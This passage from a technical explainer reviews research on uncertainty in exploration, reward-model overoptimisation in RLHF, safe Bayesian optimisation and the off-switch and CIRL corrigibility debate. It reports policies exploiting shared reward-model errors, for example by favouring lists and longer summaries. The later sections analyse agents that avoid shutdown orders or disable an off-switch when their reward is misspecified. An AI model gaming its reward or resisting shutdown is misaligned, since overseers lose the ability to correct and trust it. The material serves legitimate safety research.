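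A sign of wrong uncertainty is an exploration bonus that stays high while the agent stops reaching new places. The task score may not reveal this problem. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with a prediction-error bonus kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the score rose sharply while the agent covered less and less of the maze. When the researchers corrected the bonus for noise, the agent explored more but scored worse.

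### Subtracting the predicted noise

Their correction uses a network with two outputs. One is the forecast of the next observation, and the other, σ̂², is the squared error the network expects to make. Training minimises

error²/(2σ̂²) + (λ/2) × log σ̂²

which is smallest when σ̂² equals the average squared error divided by λ. The bonus is then

error² − η × σ̂²

With λ = 1 and η = 1, the network learns σ̂² = 0.25 for the coin, so the bonus falls to zero. The experiments on Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders used η = 2, which would give the coin a bonus of −0.25 and make the agent avoid it.

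The noise estimate can include error that comes from what the network has not yet learned. Both outputs learn from the same errors, so if a regular pattern takes a long time to learn, σ̂² can rise to match the errors first, and the bonus disappears before the agent has learned the pattern. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to remove only random error, and that the noise estimate may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent most needs it.

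They tested the method in small mazes with four or six rooms, where one action did nothing except replace about half of the next observation with random numbers. When that action was available, an agent with an ordinary error bonus visited far fewer places, but the corrected agent was barely affected. In the two games, an extra action replaced the screen with a random photograph. The corrected agent did best when this action was available, but without it, two older methods did better, including the random-network bonus described earlier. That bonus is supposed to fade as a screen becomes familiar, but it seems to fade too slowly when there are many different photographs.

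### Rewarding progress instead of error

Another approach gives a bonus when predictions improve. Random noise produces large errors but no lasting improvement, so it should earn nothing. Schmidhuber had already proposed this in 1991. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built a version for neural networks called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation, and another predicts how large the logarithm of the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

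predicted log error before the update − actual log error now

If an update halves the error from 0.5 to 0.25, the bonus is log 2, or 0.69. For the coin, both terms are log 0.25, so the bonus is zero.

The agent could instead keep a copy of the old network and compare errors directly. Hou and colleagues show that the difference can be negative even when the agent has gained information, so they predict the average earlier error instead. They also prove that, if the noise is normally distributed, their bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. The bonus is therefore large whenever the information gain is large, but it may also be large when the agent has learned little.

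In a test with handwritten digits, some images always led to the same next image and others to a random one. The progress bonus approached zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The method that subtracts predicted noise took about 400 steps and favored the random images for part of that time.

Hou and colleagues also compared exploration methods on MountainCar, a task with a car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and returned random observations.

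| Bonus | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Random network | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Error in features the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

The progress bonus had the smallest drop, but four of the six alternatives in the full comparison beat it without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because each figure averages five runs and the progress results had a spread of 14.6 cells. Lost time may account for part of every drop, since the car cannot move while the noise is on.

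When an ensemble is used to measure uncertainty, its members should eventually agree that a coin flip averages 0.5, so their disagreement should fade even though their errors do not. But this takes time, and until then the noise can still attract the agent.

In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, agents using the progress bonus visited an average of 1,348 positions across three noise conditions, 7.6% more than with the next-best method. The advantage came from the two noisy conditions, and another method did slightly better without noise. On Atari games, the progress bonus had the best score in four of six comparisons. The method that did best on ordinary Space Invaders lost its entire score when one action could bring up random pictures, while the progress bonus lost 3.9%. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents using the progress bonus reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while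 those using the random-network bonus needed 50 million.

Learning progress also has weaknesses. An agent may make almost no progress on a hard pattern for a long time, and so mistake it for noise. An agent whose network forgets can earn the same bonus repeatedly by relearning old material. An agent can also waste time on something learnable but useless, such as a television playing a long film.

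In a related method, Tinker, Doya and Tani (*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, 2024) gave an agent a bonus for observations that changed its beliefs, meaning its estimate of hidden variables describing the environment. In simulated mazes, this agent resisted random observations that hindered an agent given a bonus for prediction error. This resistance depends on the hidden variables leaving out the noise. If they encode it, random observations also change the agent's beliefs and earn the bonus.

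### Noise in the reward itself

An agent that is uncertain only about reward has less reason to watch a noisy television, because the static does not affect what it earns. It can still make the same mistake with noisy payouts. Suppose one machine pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and another always pays 0.8. If the exploration bonus equals the standard deviation of the payouts, the random machine always scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the agent keeps choosing it forever and earns 0.3 less per round, on average, than it would from the other machine. If the bonus equals the standard deviation of the estimated average, the random machine's score would fall to about 0.55 after 97 pulls, and the agent switches to the better machine once the score drops below 0.8.

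Simply avoiding noisy actions is not a solution either, because one of them may be the best. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OVD-Explorer*, try to balance the two risks in robot control tasks. In a simple version of their method, the exploration score of an action is

Φ(2βσₑ/σₐ)

where σₑ is the epistemic standard deviation, σₐ is the aleatoric one, β is a constant and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. With β = 1 and σₑ = 0.5, an action with σₐ = 0.5 scores 0.98 and one with σₐ = 2 scores 0.69. The agent still explores the noisier action, but with less priority. It searches for high scores near its current policy, so expected reward continues to influence its choices.

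This reduces wasted trials, but it can delay the discovery of a good, noisy action, because each payout carries less information and the agent needs more trials to judge the action. The score also depends on telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart, and Liu and colleagues estimate the epistemic part from only two value models. A variance estimated from two models has a typical relative error of 141%, according to the formula from Hahami and colleagues for small ensembles.

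## Optimising a policy against an uncertain reward model

An agent that tries an action because its reward is uncertain soon sees the real reward and can correct its estimate. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so its errors aren't corrected. If it overrates some kind of answer, the policy learns to give that kind more often, and the reward model's score keeps rising. An agent should therefore seek out uncertain rewards when it is gathering data, but a policy that people are going to use should usually avoid them.

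### How selection finds errors

Suppose a language model writes ten answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Nine are familiar, each with a true reward of 0 and a scoring error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The tenth is unfamiliar, with a true reward of −1 and a scoring error with a standard deviation of 1. Although the errors average zero for both kinds, the developer keeps the unfamiliar answer about one time in eight.

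Now suppose the model writes 1,000 answers in the same proportions. The best familiar answer scores about 0.3, but the best of the 100 unfamiliar ones scores about 1.5, so an unfamiliar answer scores highest almost every time. Generating more answers has raised the top score but lowered the true reward of the answer that gets it.

Even without unfamiliar answers, selecting for a high score partly selects for error. If true rewards and errors are independent and normal with mean 0, an answer with score x has an expected true reward of

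x × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true rewards and E the variance of the errors. With V = E, half of any high score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that in this simple case the true reward would still rise with the score, only more slowly. They observed it fall, so something else must also have gone wrong, such as errors that are larger for some answers than for others.

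### Reward overoptimisation

Reward overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score by exploiting its errors while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it with human raters would take very many labels, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

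They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n selection this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score follows

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n selection does best at a divergence of 4, or about 150 answers per prompt. At a divergence of 16, the whole gain has gone.

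Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty, which reduces the reward in proportion to the divergence, had an effect like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

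Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

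### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If true rewards are normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, so even perfect use of the labels can't gain more than that. The limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and only 4.9 for 100,000.

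The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for one in √M, and 57.1% for a straight line. The peak score clearly grows slowly with M, but this test barely separates the two logarithmic forms.

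Under this rule, the divergence limit K should grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels, so doubling the labels justifies raising K by about 0.7. The theory assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on anything learned about their rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection, such as choosing comparisons by uncertainty, to future work.

### One formula for optimism and pessimism

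A limit on divergence treats all departures from the original model alike, however well the reward model knows them. An uncertainty estimate can be more selective. Hahami and colleagues derive optimistic and pessimistic scores from the same starting point, the usual RLHF objective:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original policy

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, whereas in earlier formulas it was the weight on an exploration bonus. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

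When the reward r is uncertain, one option is to average exp(r/β) over the posterior. This is equivalent to using the reward

r_opt = β × log E[exp(r/β)]

where E is the average over the posterior. The exponential gives high rewards more weight than low ones, so uncertainty raises the score.

For the pessimistic version, imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior p with a less favourable distribution Q, but must pay β × KL(Q, p) for the change. The score is the lowest total of average reward and payment that the adversary can reach:

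r_pess = −β × log E[exp(−r/β)]

If the posterior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the adversary's best move is to shift the whole distribution down by some amount δ. The payment is then βδ²/(2s²), and the total is

μ − δ + βδ²/(2s²)

This is smallest at δ = s²/β, where it equals μ − s²/(2β). The optimistic score is the mirror image, μ + s²/(2β).

Suppose β = 0.2 and the developer has to score a risky answer and a safe one.

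| | Risky answer | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation, s | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Optimistic score | 1.9 | 0.725 |
| Pessimistic score | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Pessimistic score if the risky answer's s is wrongly put at 0.3 | 0.775 | 0.675 |

If the original model is equally likely to give either answer, a policy trained on the optimistic scores gives the risky answer about 360 times as often as the safe one. A policy trained on the pessimistic scores gives the safe answer about 18 times as often as the risky one.

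The last row shows that the choice of answer depends on the uncertainty estimate. The penalty grows with the square of s, so halving s removes three quarters of it, and the risky answer wins. The safe answer wins only if the risky answer's estimated s is above 0.36. Hahami and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a precondition for using the formula.

Neither score accounts for how much the reward model would learn from a label. The optimistic score is useful for gathering data only to the extent that uncertain answers are also informative to label.

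### Combining the scores of an ensemble

The pessimistic formula also connects three common rules for combining an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. As β grows, the adversary is penalised too heavily to change the posterior, and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. For a normal posterior, the formula is exactly the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

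Suppose four members of an ensemble give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1, and the variance is 0.8.

| β | Exact pessimistic score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −1.40 |
| 0.02 | −0.97 | −19.40 |

The variance rule works well for large β, but for small β it gives scores far below any member's prediction. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores reveals little about the posterior's shape beyond its mean and variance. The exact formula is also weak at small β, where a single low score can determine the result.

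### The first tests of pessimistic ensembles

The three rules come from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, which differed only in the random weights of their output layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, Coste, Anwar and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

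In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or penalising variance did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. With PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

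With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during PPO training when the policy maximised the mean reward, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the policy had evidently been moving towards answers that some members overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

These settings do not match the later theory. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the formula 1/(2β) gives λ = 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 that Coste and colleagues used. Hahami and colleagues let the two penalties have separate strengths and suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for poor calibration. A developer should therefore treat 1/(2β) as a starting point and test other values.

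### Errors that every member shares

A variance penalty works only if the ensemble's members disagree about the overrated answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often they do in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

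The reward models were similarly accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, all correctly predicted about 71% of human choices between summaries. But when one model was used to pick the best of many answers, models with different pretraining scored its picks much lower than it did. Models with the same pretraining gave those picks higher scores than the differently pretrained models did, because they made some of the same mistakes.

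Pretraining the members separately also made ensembles more useful. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered little here, and the mean usually did at least about as well as the pessimistic rules.

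A larger reward model judged these comparisons. It had trained on the same human choices as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, PaLM 2, was not trained on those choices, and its judgements showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge's did.

Even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models failed when every member rewarded the same flaw. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data, where raters showed no preference for lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer opportunities for error.

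Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness.

In the earlier example, suppose each member's error on the risky answer is the sum of two independent parts, one shared by all members with a standard deviation of 0.52 and one of its own with a standard deviation of 0.3. The total standard deviation is √(0.52² + 0.3²) = 0.6, but the disagreement between members reflects only the 0.3. A pessimistic score based on that disagreement is 0.775, so the risky answer wins. Adding more members would only make the estimate of the 0.3 more precise.

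The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, one that cannot represent the true reward.

### Pessimism without an ensemble

More recent methods obtain pessimistic scores without comparing several reward models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary reward model and trains it further. The model must keep predicting the human choices while also giving low scores, relative to a reference policy's answers, to whichever of 64 new answers it currently scores highest. The human labels keep scores high for the answers they support, while unsupported high scores fall.

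They tested this with one-billion-parameter models that summarised Reddit posts. They measured how often a larger language model judged these summaries better than human-written ones.

| Reward model used in PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that follows when PPO maximises an ordinary reward model without restraint, but it scored only 0.6 points higher than the standard method, which includes a KL penalty. The difference was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where pessimism scored 98.3% and the standard method 91.8%. The judge for that task had also supplied the training labels, so its score was the true reward.

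In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) turn an exploration bonus into a penalty by reversing its sign. The method resembles the random-network bonus for Atari games, but its small network learns to imitate the first part of the reward model rather than a random network. The small network trains on a language model's ordinary answers to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, and the developer subtracts a multiple of its imitation error from the reward. The table shows accuracy when each method picks one of 512 answers.

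| Problems | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Selecting answers by the reward model alone scored 79.3% on GSM8K when there were fewer candidates, so widening the search lowered the score. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best on the two harder datasets.

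This is good evidence that unfamiliar answers were often wrong, but weaker evidence that the penalty measures uncertainty about reward. In one of the researchers' examples, a wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty, so a preference for the usual format may explain much of the gain. The small network also learned which answers the language model usually writes, not which ones human raters had compared.

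*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* shrinks rewards toward zero where either the reward model or people's preferences are uncertain. The effect depends on where zero is, since halving a reward of 1 lowers it to 0.5 but halving −1 raises it to −0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero point arbitrary, so the developer has to choose it carefully.

These methods are hard to rank because, as *RewardUQ* notes, most studies adopt a single one without a systematic comparison.

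### When the new answer is better

The main objection to pessimism is that an uncertain new answer can be better. Even if the risky answer in the example really is worth 1.0, a policy trained on pessimistic scores rarely gives it. If the developer collects labels only on that policy's answers, the risky answer's uncertainty stays at 0.6 and its score stays at 0.1. The agent that never returned to the better slot machine had the same problem.

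There is some evidence that a KL penalty can exclude better policies. When Xu and colleagues added one to their pessimistic reward model, the win rate fell from 40.8% to 36.0%. The policy trained without the penalty had moved much further from the original, with a divergence of 114 instead of 11.6, which the penalty prevented. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise methods that keep the whole distribution of answers close to the original, because these penalise all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

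One response is to use separate policies for gathering data and for deployment. The data-gathering policy selects uncertain answers for raters to compare, for instance by choosing comparisons with high variance. The deployment policy trains on the resulting labels with pessimistic scores. In the example, the risky answer scores higher than the safe one once its standard deviation falls below 0.36. This takes about 20 comparisons between the two if the safe answer's reward is known and raters' choices keep the risky answer's mean at 1.0. If their choices instead show that the risky answer is poor, only raters will have seen it.

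Existing algorithms implement parts of this arrangement. A developer can gather the data with the exploration bonus from Chen and colleagues, but their algorithm also returns the policy trained with that bonus, so getting a cautious final policy takes another round of training. Punjwani and Goldblum found that, on maths problems, a bonus helped only when a separate model explored, which also favours keeping the exploring policy separate from the final one.

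The separation requires a second policy and a supply of new labels. Coste et al. and Xu et al. each used a fixed set of labels, and Coste et al. leave open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining the reward models on new labels.

Separate policies also do not remove errors that the reward models share. If every model in an ensemble overrates lists, choosing comparisons by disagreement will rarely show raters a list next to a plain answer of similar quality. The random pairs that a developer reserves for recalibration can help reveal such errors if they include answers from the policy intended for release.

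## Deciding when an agent should act, ask or stop

In the problems so far, a bad trial reduced the agent's reward but also taught it something. Other trials can end the learning. A robot can break its arm, a medical device can injure a patient, and a software agent can delete the only copy of a database. In such cases, the agent has to decide before acting whether it knows enough to proceed or should ask a person or do nothing. Overconfidence is especially dangerous here because the agent may not get a second trial.

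### Safe exploration with confidence bounds

SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, searches for the input x that maximizes an unknown function f while avoiding any input for which f(x) is below a safety threshold h. For example, x might be the settings of a robot's controller, and f(x) the robot's performance with those settings. Researchers have also used versions of SafeOpt to tune deep brain stimulation.

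The algorithm models f with a Gaussian process, which gives every input a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) and assumes that similar inputs have similar values. The developer supplies a few inputs already known to be safe and a limit L on how fast f can change. In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

1. It calculates a pessimistic estimate, m(x) − b × s(x), for each safe input x. The constant b sets how wide the range around the mean is.
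2. It adds any input at a distance d from x to the safe set if the pessimistic estimate minus L × d is at least h.
3. Among the safe inputs that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set, it tries the one with the widest range.

Suppose h = 0, L = 2, and a safe input has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With b = 2, its pessimistic estimate is 0.6, so every input within a distance of 0.3 counts as safe. With b = 4, the estimate falls to 0.2 and the distance to 0.1. A pessimistic reward makes an uncertain answer less attractive, but SafeOpt rules out any trial it can't establish as safe, however much reward the trial might bring.

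The guarantee rests on one assumption about calibration. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ b × s(x) for every input x and in every round

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the method to robots, derives safety from this condition. If all the ranges are right, the algorithm never tries an unsafe input. This is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which concerns averages. A range of two standard deviations contains a normally distributed error about 95% of the time, but 20 independent errors would all stay within their ranges only 39% of the time.

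### How common practice breaks the guarantee

A valid b is the sum of two terms. One grows with the noise and the amount of data, and the other is the norm of f, which measures how large and uneven the function is relative to the smoothness the model assumes. Most published implementations skip this calculation and set b to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when b is too small. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10, for which a valid b must exceed 10, and drew 10,000 random datasets from each. With b = 2, the function left its range somewhere for an average of 27% of datasets, though the rate varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, allowing a failure probability of 1%.

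| How b was set | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant, b = 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with a norm of 2.5, which is too low | 1,338 |
| Calculated with the true norm | 0 |

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of it and found none that would let engineers derive an upper limit from what they realistically know. A very high guess makes the ranges so wide that the safe set stops growing. The developer can't tune b by trial and error either, since each failed trial causes the harm that the method should prevent.

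*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while that safety depends on a numerical limit on the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from the data as they arrive. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) is also motivated by the difficulty of setting this limit.

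Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, which leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. After observing a value y at one input, LoSBO accepts another input at a distance d as safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. With y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, everything within 0.45 is safe. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe input to try, so wrong uncertainty can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one.

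The rule still fails if L or E is too small. But an engineer may know how sharply a machine's performance can change or how inaccurate a sensor can be, whereas the norm has no such practical meaning. LoSBO explored well in the experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that it always will.

### Curious agents in dangerous environments

SafeOpt starts with inputs known to be safe, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not have. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens without that assumption.

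Their theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities. Such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it if nothing better is possible from inside the trap. Thompson sampling meets a version in which the shortfall disappears on average over time.

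Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true environment does not offer close to the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, they prove that any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way of destroying itself. The conclusion is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only on average, such as those using Thompson sampling. These agents may continue to have opportunities to destroy themselves, but not for a steady share of their time.

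The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. If it gave up some risky course of action, its data could never rule out an environment that has behaved like the real one so far but would pay the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop trying that course of action. If each try carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

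The theorem gives no time frame, and it covers only agents that do not rule out any computable environment. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward can decide to stop exploring, and whether that is wise depends on its prior. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. After a failed try at step 100, trying again is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops and would never find out if the action started giving a reward at step 200.

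Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, defers to the mentor more often when it expects the mentor's actions to cause a larger change in its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

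One experiment placed Mentee in a 10 by 10 grid where about a fifth of the cells held traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

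The proof does not show that Mentee is safe overall, because the agent can still enter a trap while pursuing reward. The mentor also has to be trustworthy. If the mentor can recognise dangerous actions in advance, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the mentor veto them. Mentee is meant for cases where a person avoids a complicated danger out of habit but would not recognise it in someone else's plan.

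### The off-switch game

Mentee asks in order to learn what to do, but an agent may already have a plan and need to decide whether to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot is designed to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

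Suppose the action is good, worth +1, with probability 0.6 and bad, worth −1, otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A well-informed person allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6. In general, the gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's utility and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's choice has to depend on U. A switch that went off at random would carry no information, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

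Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the action is good with probability 0.99. It values acting at 0.98 and asking at 0.99, so it expects to gain only 0.01 by asking. If asking also reduces the payoff by 0.05, the robot acts. The true value of acting is 0.2, while asking would have been worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so overconfidence lowers the expected payoff by 0.35.

Human error has the same effect as a cost. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking costs c, and the robot gives the action a probability p of at least 0.5 of being good, the gain from asking is

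(1 − p) − e − c

The robot therefore asks only when its own doubt exceeds the person's error rate plus the cost.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Gain, free and error-free | Gain, c = 0.05 | Gain, c = 0.05 and e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They pointed out that ignoring a person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

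Making the robot permanently doubtful is a poor remedy. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy signal of the person's preferences, its average value to the person was highest when its stated uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra doubt strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced that value, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them what the action is worth, and then decide for itself.

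### Carey's objection and the replies

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a wrong prior or reward function can remove an agent's incentive to defer. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent replace −50 with +54.

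An agent with this error is still uncertain, but both of the values it considers, 2 and 54, are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the highest possible reward in the game. A shutdown order doesn't help, because the agent sees no reason to obey it. The agent's uncertainty leaves out the possibility of losing 50, just as an ensemble's uncertainty can leave out the truth when its members share an error.

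Carey then considers an agent whose code forces it to obey the shutdown order. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the agent can avoid the point at which it would receive the order, the faulty version does so. Giving the agent, on shutdown, the reward it otherwise expected helps only when avoiding that point would leave the agent worse off. If avoiding it brings even a slight benefit, the agent still does so.

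Another proposal has the agent follow orders for a trial period and defer permanently if its model predicts those orders badly. Carey gives a counterexample in which the agent can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It seems to predict the person's orders perfectly, then chooses the bad action every time.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether an agent's disobedience is useful or a flaw. If an agent has the correct posterior and disobeys a person only when it expects to do better, it will do at least as well on average as if it had always obeyed. But Carey argues that nobody can count on the posterior being correct in an emergency.

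In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave accept that wrong models are a problem but answer that any method can fail if developers implement it badly. They examine how much the result depends on three other assumptions, which are that there is only one round, the person is rational, and the agent can ask questions without penalty. With more than one round, for example, an agent that shuts down also loses its later chances to learn and act.

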